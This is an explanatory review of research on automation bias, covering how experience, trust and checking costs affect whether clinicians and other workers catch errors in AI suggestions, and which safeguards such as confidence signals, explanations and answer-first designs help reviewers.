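In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to rely on them. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

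| Radiologists | Rated correctly, right suggestion | Rated correctly, wrong suggestion | Bias score for suggestions that were too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 4.0 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 2.4 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 1.2 |

When the AI's suggestion was right, inexperienced, moderately experienced and very experienced radiologists were almost equally accurate, so a hospital that looked only at those cases couldn't tell who was relying on the AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the very experienced radiologists rated five or six of the 12 mammograms correctly, the inexperienced ones rated two or three correctly, and the moderately experienced ones did barely better than that. Radiologists evidently need a lot of experience before they get much better at rejecting wrong suggestions.

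Even the very experienced radiologists misrated 54.5% of the mammograms for which the AI suggested a wrong rating, but the suggestion did not necessarily cause every mistake. As Diagnostic Imaging notes, the experiment did not compare these results with the radiologists' performance without AI. They would presumably have made some mistakes unaided, since they disagreed with the correct rating about one time in five even when the AI suggested it. The 54.5% also includes cases where a radiologist rejected the AI's suggestion but chose a different wrong rating, so it is an upper limit on how often they adopted the wrong suggestion.

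The bias score in the last column measures how strongly readers followed suggestions that were too high, which can lead to unnecessary tests. Suggestions that are too low can lead radiologists to miss cancers. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes another study, in which the AI failed to flag some cancers and the median share of cancers that radiologists detected fell from 71% to 39%. The radiologists also spent less time looking at these cases, which is unusually direct evidence that they checked less, rather than checking and then deferring to the AI.

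### Experience in judging wounds

A larger experiment also found an advantage for experienced staff, but it is less clear that they were better at rejecting wrong advice. *Impact of AI recommendation correctness on diagnostic accuracy in clinical decision-making* (Kücking, Busch and colleagues, 2026) tested 223 physicians and nurses, who judged from photographs whether the skin around a wound was macerated (softened by prolonged moisture). They first judged six images without AI, then six with a recommendation from an image classifier (not a language model), making 1,338 decisions in the second round.

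The odds of a correct decision were ten times higher with a correct recommendation than with a wrong one. The paper's abstract describes participants as ten times more likely to decide correctly, which misreads the statistic. Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. If someone is right 50% of the time after a wrong recommendation, an odds ratio of 10 means they are right about 91% of the time after a correct one. A tenfold rise in the percentage would be impossible here, since health professionals in a related paper, *Diagnostic accuracy differences in detecting wound maceration between humans and artificial intelligence*, already averaged 79.3% without AI.

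People with longer work experience were more accurate, with an odds ratio of 1.89, which in the same example would raise accuracy from 50% to about 65%. People who had performed well without AI were also more accurate (2.44), as were those with a relevant formal qualification (1.40). All three factors mattered much less than whether the recommendation was right.

These odds ratios combine decisions where the recommendation was right with those where it was wrong, so experienced staff may have rejected more of the wrong recommendations, accepted more of the right ones, or both. According to Kücking's *Automation Bias in AI-Decision Support*, an earlier report from the project, the researchers never told participants that a recommendation could be wrong. Doctors and lawyers who use language models have generally heard that the models make mistakes, so they may be more suspicious than the participants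 were.

### Beginners gain more from good advice

Beginners also have more to gain from following AI suggestions. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 28 physicians at a hospital in Chengdu, seven at each of four levels, from doctors just out of residency to consultant haematologists (blood specialists). Each physician diagnosed five real cases from the admission record, then answered again after seeing ten possible diagnoses from OpenAI's o1 model, and a third time after reading the model's reasoning.

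The list of diagnoses significantly improved the answers of the two groups without specialist training in blood diseases. The haematologists did not improve significantly, probably because most of their first answers were already good. After seeing the list, the four groups no longer differed significantly, although with seven people in each, the study could have missed quite large differences. Reading the model's reasoning did not significantly improve the answers further.

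Yu and colleagues also report that physicians were far less likely to improve when the correct diagnosis was missing from the AI's list, with an odds ratio of 45.9. The 95% confidence interval runs from 6.2 to 5,868, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. The result also follows partly from how the study defined improvement. An answer counted as improved only if the physician reached the correct diagnosis, and when the list left it out, the physician had to think of it unaided. Failing to do so doesn't mean the AI misled them. Physicians rated these lists poorly, but only after the researchers had revealed the true diagnosis, so the ratings don't show that anyone spotted the problem in time.

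Yi, Chae and colleagues (2026) measured acceptance more directly in *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*. Thirteen clinicians in Seoul classified 100 images of the eardrum, then classified them again three months later with predictions from an AI image classifier that was right on 95 of them. The clinician's first diagnosis differed from the AI's in 499 of the 1,300 cases. The researchers counted the AI's diagnosis as accepted if the clinician switched to it the second time.

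| Clinicians | AI diagnosis accepted after initial disagreement | Accuracy without AI | Accuracy with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 professors | 65.8% | 78.7% | 89.7% |
| 5 senior residents | 84.0% | 65.0% | 93.8% |
| 5 junior residents | 79.7% | 54.4% | 86.6% |

The professors were the least influenced by the AI, and their accuracy suffered as a result. With AI support, the senior residents overtook them. A clinician who had copied every prediction without looking at the images would have scored 95%, higher than any of the three groups. The test somewhat overstates the AI's accuracy, because the researchers had discarded every image on which two experts disagreed. Some clinicians may also have changed their minds over the three months for reasons unrelated to the AI.

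The median time per image was three seconds in both sessions, so there is little sign that clinicians spent extra time weighing the AI's view against their own. Unchecked acceptance worked well here because the system was almost always right. The results don't show whether the professors were better at recognising the five images it got wrong, where their independence would be most useful.

### Do physicians with AI training check better?

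Many employers train their staff to guard against AI errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a preprint by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues, reports the most relevant test of this approach, a randomised trial in Pakistan from 20 June to 15 August 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them, and how to evaluate their output critically.

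The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, conventional reference sources, or both. The researchers left ChatGPT's recommendations unaltered for half of the physicians and planted errors in three of the six for the other half. About 70% of participants in both arms chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

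Three physicians then scored the answers without knowing which study group they came from. They assessed the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps.

| Outcome | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
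| Leading diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

The averages cover all six cases, but only three contained planted errors. If the errors didn't affect the other three cases, the reasoning score fell by about 28 points on each case with bad advice. If the errors also didn't affect the 30% who didn't consult ChatGPT, the loss among those who did was about 40 points (28 ÷ 0.7). Both figures are rough, but they suggest that the headline difference understates the effect of a wrong recommendation on physicians who read it.

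However, the comparison group received correct recommendations rather than none. These may have raised its scores, in which case part of the 14-point gap comes from the other group missing that help, not from the errors harming it.

The trial shows that a 20-hour course is not enough to protect physicians from wrong advice. It can't show whether the course helped, because everyone had taken it. Untrained physicians might have lost the same 14 points or more. A later trial of nudges also enrolled only AI-trained physicians, so it can't answer the question either. To answer it, researchers would need to randomly assign physicians to take the course or not, then give both groups the same faulty advice.

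In *Augmentation or erosion*, a review centred on nine studies, Sánchez (2026) concludes that the evidence of harm from relying on AI comes from single studies or limited designs, and doesn't establish how large or lasting the harm is. The review also describes a randomised trial in which physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74%, while the model alone scored 92%. The physicians with access apparently failed to benefit from a good deal of correct advice. Training that only made people more suspicious of AI could therefore make them less accurate when the system is right, so training has to help them tell good advice from bad.

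### Doctorates and AI-written abstracts

Expertise in writing may also affect how much people change an AI draft. The *Accepted with Minor Revisions* experiment recruited 300 people with a background in computer science to edit three abstracts each, and analysed the work of 297. Some received the original abstracts of published papers, and others received versions that GPT-4o wrote from the papers' findings. Participants had a reason to edit carefully, because they could earn a $15 bonus if reviewers accepted one of their abstracts, chosen at random.

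Participants who were not told who had written the abstracts edited the AI ones less than the human ones, by an average of about 63 characters, or roughly ten words. Those with doctorates, however, edited the AI abstracts more. The paper suggests that experienced academics recognise the peculiarities of AI prose, while less experienced writers mistake its fluency for quality. That is plausible, but people with doctorates may also differ from the others in ways besides experience.

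The experiment also doesn't show that people with doctorates checked the content better. Participants could check the abstract against the paper's findings, which appeared next to it, but the researchers planted no errors for them to find. Reviewers accepted similar shares of the edited abstracts, 70.6% of those that began as AI text and 73.0% of those that began as human text.

Telling participants that an abstract came from AI didn't make them edit it more. The average edit fell from 245 to 211 characters, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People who said they would use AI for this kind of writing edited less when they knew the source, but the researchers tested many such characteristics, so one or two would probably stand out by chance.

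People with higher degrees aren't reliably more resistant to AI either. In the Greek grading experiment, teachers with postgraduate degrees were, if anything, more swayed when harsh marks were labeled as coming from AI.

### Are some people habitual accepters?

One Davis physician changed 1.9% of the words in their notes and another changed 69.3%, while 49% of the teachers on Tutoria never edited a comment. These differences don't establish that some people accept whatever the AI gives them, because the users worked on different drafts, and someone with simple cases and good drafts has little to change. To identify habitual accepters, researchers would have to give several people the same wrong suggestions and find that the same individuals kept accepting them.

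The mammography experiment comes close, because every radiologist faced 12 wrong suggestions. Suppose that all the inexperienced readers were equally good and each had a 19.8% chance of rating any of these mammograms correctly. Their scores would still differ through luck, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of

√(0.198 × 0.802 ÷ 12) ≈ 0.115, or 11.5 percentage points

The actual standard deviation was 14.0 points. For moderately experienced readers it was 11.6, compared with the 12.5 expected from chance alone, and for very experienced readers it was 9.1, compared with 14.4. Within each group, the radiologists differed about as much as equally careful people would by chance. This is only a rough check, because the groups were small and some mammograms were harder than others, which reduces the spread expected from chance. Individuals could still differ, but there is no sign in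 these results of a distinct group who accept everything.

Luck could also make some physicians in Biro's simulation with patient messages look as if they accept AI drafts without checking them. If all 20 physicians had the same two-thirds chance of missing each of the four errors, about four of them would miss all four (20 × (2/3)⁴). A manager might single out these four physicians for retraining, although they would be no less careful than the others.

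Editing habits seem to vary a good deal from person to person. In the abstracts experiment, edits to unlabelled AI text averaged 245 characters with a standard deviation of 307, and almost none of the variation came from which abstract a participant received. The paper attributes the variation mainly to individual style. Participants' trust in AI and familiarity with it had little influence on how much they edited, and in the wound experiment trust had no significant effect on accuracy. An employer would learn more about which staff miss errors by planting a few and checking the results than by asking staff how much they trust AI.

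### Which group differences have other studies confirmed?

The best-supported difference is that less experienced clinicians gain more from correct suggestions, which both the blood disease and the ear studies found. There is less evidence that wrong suggestions also mislead them more easily, and it comes mainly from the mammography experiment, which gave 27 radiologists simulated AI advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) states more generally that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong AI output more often, but it cites only the earlier report from the wound project. That report gives the mammography result some independent support, though it also comes from judgements about images.

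The evidence that people with doctorates edit more heavily comes only from the abstracts experiment, and the evidence that women are more accurate (odds ratio 1.55) comes only from the wound experiment. None of these trials compared physicians with and without AI training.

None of these experiments compared beginners with experts on a complete document, such as a visit note or a legal brief, that contained planted errors. Experience might help more there than with mammograms, because a senior clinician knows what a note about chest pain should include and may notice an omission. But it might also help less, because senior staff often have the least time to read. The practice group leader in *Johnson v. Dunn* had enough experience to check the citations but relied on colleagues to do it.

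## How much trust does it take before people stop checking?

In a simple model where checking a draft takes one minute and a missed error wastes a little over three hours, checking stops being worth the time once the reviewer believes that fewer than about one draft in 120 is wrong. That threshold changes a great deal with how hard the check is and who bears the loss. Studies of real people are broadly consistent with the model's prediction that checking declines as trust grows, but none of those described below found a level of trust at which it suddenly stops.

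### When is a check worth the time?

Suppose a physician is deciding whether to compare an AI-drafted note with the recording of the visit. On average, the check pays when

p × d × L > c

Here p is the chance, as the physician sees it, that the draft contains an error, and d is the chance that checking finds an error if there is one. L is the loss the physician expects from a missed error, and c is the cost of the check, both in minutes. The left side is the loss that a check can be expected to prevent. The threshold is the value of p at which the two sides are equal:

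p* = c ÷ (d × L)

If a check takes one minute and finds 60% of errors, and a missed error wastes 200 minutes, checking saves time overall only when more than about 0.8% of drafts are wrong (1 ÷ (0.6 × 200)). A physician who thinks 2% of drafts are wrong expects each one-minute check to save 2.4 minutes. A physician who thinks 0.5% are wrong expects it to save only 0.6 minutes and skips it.

Because p is the physician's belief about how many drafts are wrong, a physician can reason correctly and still make a bad decision. If 5% of drafts are wrong but the physician believes only 0.5% are, the physician skips checks that would save six minutes each.

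The idea is old in engineering. According to *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, models of how people supervise machines assume that attention depends on the expected value of information and how hard it is to get.

### Hard checks and other people's losses

| Situation | Cost (c) | Chance of finding an error (d) | Loss (L) | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
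| Starting example | 1 minute | 60% | 200 minutes | 0.8% |
| Errors are harder to find | 1 minute | 20% | 200 minutes | 2.5% |
| The check takes longer | 5 minutes | 60% | 200 minutes | 4.2% |
| The reviewer counts a tenth of the loss | 1 minute | 60% | 20 minutes | 8.3% |
| All three changes | 5 minutes | 20% | 20 minutes | 125% |

In the last row the threshold is above 100%, so the reviewer wouldn't bother to check even a draft they knew to be wrong.

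The fourth row matters most for patients and clients, who usually suffer more from an error than the person who approved it. If a missed error takes 20 minutes of the physician's time and 180 of the patient's, a physician who considers only their own time stops checking when the chance of an error falls below 8.3%. But checking saves the two of them time overall until that chance falls below 0.8%. Most physicians care what happens to their patients, which brings the two thresholds closer.

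The model also leaves out false alarms. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. They caught 44% of the errors that researchers had planted, ranging from 29% when the AI's rating was two points off to 55% when it was four points off. They also objected to 10% of the correct ratings. With a 44% chance of finding an error, the threshold in the starting example rises to 1.1%. If each false alarm took another five minutes to resolve, the threshold would rise to about 1.7%.

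### Checking less without stopping

Reviewers can also skim a draft, which the simple model doesn't allow for. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, models a reviewer who chooses how long to check. In the main example, finding an error takes five minutes on average, repairing it takes ten minutes and missing it loses 600 minutes. At those values, checking isn't worthwhile below an error rate of about 0.85%.

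Above that rate, the best checking time rises with the logarithm of the error rate. It is about 12 minutes when 10% of drafts are wrong, four minutes at 2% and less than one minute at 1%. Even a reviewer who always spent the best amount of time checking would therefore gradually check less as the AI improved, and would appear to be losing interest.

In the model, this reviewer also lets errors through in about 0.85% of drafts, whether the AI is wrong 2% or 30% of the time. A better AI would save time but wouldn't make the final documents more accurate until it was good enough to leave unchecked. However, this result holds only if the reviewer knows the true error rate, and Lijo found that it fails when the chance of finding an error grows differently with time.

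A reviewer who thinks the AI is ten times more accurate than it is can look very productive. If the true error rate is above 8.5%, they save about 12 minutes per draft but lose about 33 minutes overall after someone deals with the extra errors.

Lijo tested some of these predictions on AI reviewers, which checked figures in AI-drafted company briefs against official filings. When the prompt gave the true error rate, the reviewer switched between checking and not checking near the break-even point set by the costs in the prompt. When the prompt gave a tenth of the true rate, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of briefs instead of none. The threshold was sharp, but the test used one language model that was given explicit costs, and people rarely know those costs and may not calculate at all.

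### How many good drafts justify trust?

Reviewers usually have to judge an AI's error rate from experience, and a run of good drafts is weaker evidence than it seems. After 100 carefully checked drafts with no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. By the formula Lijo uses, a reviewer would need about 360 error-free drafts in a row to be confident that the rate was below the 0.8% threshold. The physicians in the Davis pilot used their scribe for an average of 243 notes each over two months, and even an error-free run of that length would have been too short.

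Reviewers also learn from checks that miss errors. If 1% of drafts are wrong and a physician catches 60% of the errors, they will see an error in only 0.6% of drafts. That is below the threshold, so they may stop checking even though it is still worthwhile. Once they stop, they see even fewer errors and have little reason to start again until a patient complains.

Seeing a system make errors early on may lead people to check it more. *Check the box!*, a study of AI in personnel selection, cites earlier research in which people who had encountered a system's errors during their training verified its output more afterwards.

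### Rare errors are easier to miss

So far the chance of finding an error has been a fixed number, but it probably falls as errors become rarer. In *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* (2024), Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues asked online participants to look for a perfect T among similar L-like shapes in 120 images. A simulated AI drew a box around the supposed T. The researchers warned participants that the AI might not always be right, and varied its accuracy from 50% to 95%.

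When the AI was very accurate, participants became less likely to notice its errors. They were much worse at finding a T the AI had missed than at rejecting a box it had drawn around the wrong shape. Omissions from visit notes are hard to catch for the same reason.

The study may exaggerate the effect of accuracy. Matzen and colleagues excluded anyone who classified fewer than 60% of the images correctly. A participant who only followed the boxes could fail that test when the AI was right half the time, but would easily pass when it was right 95% of the time. The stakes were also very low. In a first experiment without AI, 21 of 57 participants responded at random, much as the model would predict for people who lose nothing by being wrong.

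People miss rare things without AI too. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), people who labelled data missed a larger share of targets when targets were rarer. In one of its studies, they missed more than half when 10% of the items were targets. Many AI systems now have error rates far below 10%.

*Influence of being videotaped on the prevalence effect during visual search* found that participants missed fewer targets when a camera was recording them, perhaps because a mistake would be more embarrassing. The improvement was barely statistically significant, and the rarity of the targets had a much larger effect.

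A more accurate AI can therefore make checking less valuable, because there are fewer errors to find and each is easier to miss. If rarity cut the chance of catching an error from 60% to 30%, the threshold in the starting example would double to 1.7%.

The final documents may still improve even if reviewers miss a larger share of errors. If an AI system's error rate fell from 20% to 2% while the share of errors that reviewers missed doubled from 30% to 60%, the error rate in the final documents would fall from 6% to 1.2%. But reviewers would contribute less to that result, and the remaining errors would be the ones that people find hardest to spot.

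### A cliff or a slope?

*Transparent systems, opaque results* summarises research on automated diagnosis showing that people rely on a system more as it becomes more reliable, but by less than the improvement justifies. This suggests that reliance grows gradually, and that people rely on very good systems too little rather than too much. The finding is compatible with Matzen's results, because someone can waste time doubting correct answers and still miss the occasional wrong one.

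Average checking can also decline gradually when each person stops abruptly. If five physicians stop checking when they believe the error rate has fallen below 8%, 4%, 2%, 1% and 0.5% respectively, the share who check falls from 100% to 80%, then to 60%, and so on as the AI improves. With hundreds of physicians, the steps would blur into a smooth curve. To tell whether individuals stop gradually or abruptly, researchers would have to give the same person many drafts at different stated error rates and log what they checked each time.

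### Do people defer more when checking is difficult?

In their review of AI in medical education, Liu and colleagues report that people are more likely to defer to an AI system when its output is harder to verify. They cite a 2017 systematic review by Lyell and Coiera, which predates today's language models. The finding fits the simple model, where a harder check takes more effort or finds fewer errors.

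Computer science students also seem to check AI output more when checking takes less effort. In *Understanding Student Use of Large Language Models Across Computer Science Subfields* (2026), 87.8% of students on an algorithms assignment said they had tested the AI's output, compared with 27.5% on a human-computer interaction assignment. A student can run an algorithm on a few examples in seconds, but there may be no quick way to test whether an interface is well designed.

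Help that speeds up checking can also make people miss more errors. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) gave people different kinds of help in judging answers that an AI system had extracted from documents. Explanations from a language model let people decide quickly but made them less likely to detect errors. Irons and colleagues also found preliminary evidence that people over-relied on the AI more when the answers were complex.

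### What workers say about trust and checking

Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week. They described 936 tasks and reported thinking critically during 59% of them. They also answered "How confident are you in the ability of GenAI to do this task?" on a scale from 1 to 5.

Each extra point of confidence in the AI roughly halved the odds that a participant reported critical thinking. For someone with a 60% chance of reporting it, one more point would lower the chance to about 43%. Participants who were more confident in their own ability to do the task or to evaluate the AI's output were more likely to report thinking critically. The statistical method assumes a smooth relationship, so it could not have revealed a sharp threshold.

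General trust in AI made no detectable difference once Lee and colleagues accounted for confidence in the AI on the particular task. Checking seems to depend on whether someone thinks the AI can do that task, which is closer to p in the model than general trust is.

The reasons participants gave for not thinking critically also fit the model fairly well.

| Part of the model | Reason given | Participants, out of 319 |
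|---|---|---|
| Low believed chance of error (p) | They trusted or relied on the AI | 83 |
| Low chance of finding an error (d) | They found the output hard to inspect, for example because they lacked knowledge of the subject | 58 |
| Small loss (L) | The task seemed trivial | 55 |
| High cost of checking (c) | They lacked time | 44 |
| Loss or duty falls on someone else (L) | It wasn't part of their job | 11 |

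One participant, who wrote marketing material with ChatGPT, left the checking to another part of the team. A sales representative said they had little time to think about the output because they had a daily quota and could lose their job if they missed it. But 116 participants, including a pharmacist who feared suspension, said the possibility of a bad outcome had made them think critically.

The survey results are self-reported, and "critical thinking" included setting goals, improving prompts and changing the tone of a text, as well as verification. Someone could therefore answer yes without checking a single fact. The survey also can't show that confidence caused people to think less, since easy tasks may both inspire confidence and need less thought.

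A much larger survey, *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (KPMG and the University of Melbourne, 2025), asked employees directly how often at work they had "Relied on AI output without evaluating the information". The widely quoted result is that 66% had done so, but this combines the 24% who answered "rarely" with the 42% who answered "sometimes", "often" or "very often". The other 34% answered "never". The 66% is the share of respondents who had ever done this, not the share of AI outputs that nobody evaluated.

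The University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* reports that the survey covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. Melbourne Business School's *Media and Events* gives the number of workers as more than 32,000. The survey also asked employees how often they did things such as verifying the accuracy of AI output before using it and considering the tool's limitations. On average, only about half said they did these things most of the time or always.

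In KPMG's statistical model, employees who trusted AI more at work engaged with it less critically, even after the researchers accounted for how much they knew about AI. Employees who knew more about AI engaged with it more critically, and this link was stronger. Yet employees with AI training were more likely than others to report both regular critical engagement (53% against 40%) and complacent or inappropriate use (63% against 46%). The measure of complacent or inappropriate use includes behavior such as uploading company data to public tools, so it doesn't measure checking alone.

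### What people do

People's answers depend heavily on how researchers ask about checking. Between 93% and 100% of the computer science students who used AI on an assignment said they had verified the output in at least one way. In KPMG's survey, 76% of students who used AI said they had at some point relied on its output without evaluating it. Both can be true if students usually check but occasionally don't. The computer science students' most consistently used method was "manual reasoning", which may mean anything from working through a proof to deciding that an answer looks right.

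*Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) recorded how often users of several chatbots hovered over or clicked on the sources cited in answers. ChatGPT had the highest rates, at about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. Users evidently didn't check more when a system's references were less accurate, and most remained satisfied. Some may have known the answer already or looked it up elsewhere, so a missing click doesn't prove that the answer went unchecked.

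Opinions about AI output are also a poor substitute for observing behaviour. Most of the physicians in Biro's simulation called the drafts safe after missing errors in them. The experts in *EduPanel* agreed much less with wrong AI ratings than with correct ones, but they revised their own ratings about as often after seeing a wrong one (21%) as a correct one (17%).

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) recorded how much participants agreed with a language model and how much they checked its responses. They answered questions with the model's help and could check its responses by following links or searching the web. Some also saw one of several displays of how uncertain the model was. One display increased agreement and a different one reduced checking, so a high rate of agreement doesn't show how much people checked.

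When the display showed a single level of uncertainty for the whole answer, participants did less outside checking of correct answers than of wrong ones, which suggests that a confidence signal can direct checking to the answers that need it. A display that broke the uncertainty down within the answer raised self-reported reliance on the AI to 74%, from 68% with no display. One participant who saw this version said they hadn't verified an answer because the AI had summarised all the key information, but they couldn't have known that without looking at the sources.

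## Which safeguards make reviewers catch more errors?

In a 2026 randomised trial, physicians who saw a colour-coded confidence signal beside each AI recommendation scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than physicians who saw the recommendation alone. Software can also find most false citations in legal briefs, but it raises many false alarms. The evidence for making people answer before they see the AI's answer is mixed, and the support for several other safeguards is mostly reasoning.

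A safeguard works if it reduces the share of errors that reviewers miss. An increase in editing isn't enough to show this. A safeguard can also make reviewers reject correct drafts, so its effect on correct drafts matters too.

### A traffic light beside each recommendation

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested the confidence signal on 72 physicians trained in using AI. The paper is a preprint, posted on 2 June 2026 before any journal had peer-reviewed it.

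Each physician worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted serious errors in three of the six. The control group saw only the recommendations. The treatment group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical datasets, plus a confidence rating and a red, orange or green light for each case.

According to the trial's registration, as reproduced on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, three language models from different companies rated their confidence in each recommendation, and the average rating determined the colour of the light. The light was red if the average fell below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, green if it was 100%, and orange in between. For example, if ChatGPT's usual accuracy were 90%, ratings of 95%, 90% and 70% would average 85%, so the light would be red.

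The 95% confidence interval for the 7.6-point difference runs from 1.4 to 13.9, so the benefit could be slight or substantial. Syfrah (2026), another copy of the registration, gives the scoring rules. The most accurate leading diagnosis earned 18 points and one that was only reasonable earned nine, while most other answers earned one point each. A physician who adopted a wrong diagnosis from ChatGPT would therefore have lost many points.

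Even so, the score averages all six cases, including three in which ChatGPT was right, so it isn't a miss rate. If the whole benefit came from the three flawed cases, it would be about 15 points in each. But a green light may also have persuaded some physicians to accept good advice they would otherwise have ignored, which would raise the score without helping them catch more errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, the team's earlier trial, found that similar errors lowered physicians' scores by 14 points. The signal might therefore recover about half of such a loss, though the comparison is loose because the two trials used different versions of ChatGPT.

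The light may also work less well in ordinary use. The researchers inserted the errors themselves, so the three models were judging mistakes that ChatGPT had not made on its own. Language models often make the same mistakes, and an error that all three shared could get a green light. One of the three was GPT-5.1, which produced the recommendations. The treatment group saw both the light and the general accuracy figure, so the trial can't show which one caused the effect. The light is the more likely cause, since only the light marked which cases needed physicians' attention.

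The signal should take little time to read. A physician can see a colour at a glance and spend longer only on the cases it marks as doubtful.

### Explanations and wrong diagnoses

An explanation might also help reviewers find mistakes. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested this with 101 American radiologists, who each diagnosed 20 patients from a short description and at least one scan. Some radiologists had no AI support. The rest saw GPT-4's answers, including any mistakes, in one of three formats.

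| Format | GPT-4 correct | Radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI (95% confidence interval) | Wrong diagnosis followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, little or no explanation | 75% | +5.0 points (−1.8 to 11.8) | 25.0% to 30.6% |
| Ranked list of five diagnoses, each briefly justified | 65% (first on the list) | +2.5 points (−4.0 to 9.0) | 63.3% to 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning to one diagnosis | 80% | +12.2 points (5.3 to 19.2) | 30.4% |

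In the last column, the lower figure in each range is for wrong diagnoses with a correct explanation, and the higher figure is for those with a wrong explanation.

Step-by-step reasoning helped most, and Spitzer and colleagues conclude that it helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors. The table supports this conclusion only when step-by-step reasoning is compared with the ranked list. Radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis about as often when they saw the full reasoning as when they saw almost no explanation. The reasoning seems to have helped mainly when GPT-4 was right, because radiologists then followed its diagnosis more than 90% of the time.

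GPT-4 was also right slightly more often in the step-by-step format, which could account for part of the gain. Step-by-step reasoning had no significant advantage in the cases where GPT-4 did equally well or badly in every format. Across all cases, its advantage was still significant after adjusting for GPT-4's correctness.

The ranked list gives clearer reason for caution. In three of the 20 cases, the right diagnosis was on the list but not at the top. Radiologists still followed a wrong first choice most of the time, perhaps because a list of five looks complete and discourages people from considering a sixth. This format might have seemed the safest of the three, because physicians often use such lists to avoid settling on a diagnosis too early.

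All these figures understate the miss rate, because a radiologist who rejected GPT-4's wrong diagnosis may have chosen a different wrong one. The step-by-step answers averaged 189 words and the single diagnoses 63, a difference of about half a minute's reading.

*AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper about manipulation by chatbots, cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only if checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem unaided. This fits the idea that people check when it takes little effort. A physician can quickly check an explanation that points to a line in the patient's record, but must redo most of the work if the explanation only argues for the diagnosis.

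### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

A physician who decides what a patient's symptoms suggest before opening the AI draft has something to compare it with. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca and colleagues tested three designs, called cognitive forcing functions, that encourage people to form their own view first. One group gave their own answer and could change it after seeing the AI's. A second group waited 30 seconds for the AI's suggestion, and a third saw it only if they asked.

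The designs reduced overreliance compared with ordinary explanations. But according to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), people often found the most effective ones frustrating or cumbersome. Annoyed staff tend to find ways around a safeguard.

*AI Watchdog* cites a less encouraging experiment, in which 373 participants judged the risk of violence in psychiatric cases. Three forcing designs did not reduce the bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people who don't much enjoy effortful thinking, who may need the most help.

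In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a 2025 radiography study, participants interpreted medical images and could then change their answers after seeing the AI's feedback. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 when it was wrong (9.6 among students). Answering first therefore doesn't always stop people from abandoning a correct answer. It may make them do so less often, but testing that would require a comparison group that saw the AI's answer from the start.

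In *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024), the experiment closest to reviewing a draft, people improved AI-written replies based on a document. Half the tasks contained planted hallucinations. Depending on their group, participants wrote their own reply first, read the source document first or used a highlighting feature. *Who Does What?* (2026), a paper on the roles people give language models, cites work on these three designs as evidence that forcing measures like these can sometimes make automation bias worse.

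Answering first may also reduce the benefit of good advice. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which diagnostic suggestions improved accuracy if physicians saw them before forming a first hypothesis, but had little effect if they came afterwards.

The extra time depends on how much people have to write before seeing the AI's version. A physician who writes a whole visit note first saves no time, but one who types only a likely diagnosis and a next step might need just 20 seconds. The teaching assistants in the machine learning course did no extra work by grading before they saw the AI's comment, since they had to grade each answer anyway.

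### Software that checks citations

Software could do some of the checking itself. To test this for legal citations, Liu and colleagues built LePhantomCite, a set of 1,300 short texts, most of them excerpts from real appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021. They inserted errors of five kinds:

- a case that doesn't exist
- a case name that doesn't match the reference
- a wrong page number
- an altered quotation
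- a real case cited for something it doesn't establish

The checker is a language model with access to a legal database and the web. It lists every case, quotation and legal claim in the excerpt, then looks them up one at a time. After each search, it marks each item on the list as correct, hallucinated or still pending. It stops when it has checked everything or taken 30 steps.

| Checker | Errors found | Flags that were real errors |
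|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 without searching | 58.2% | 36.9% |
| GPT-5 with searching | 84.4% | 40.8% |
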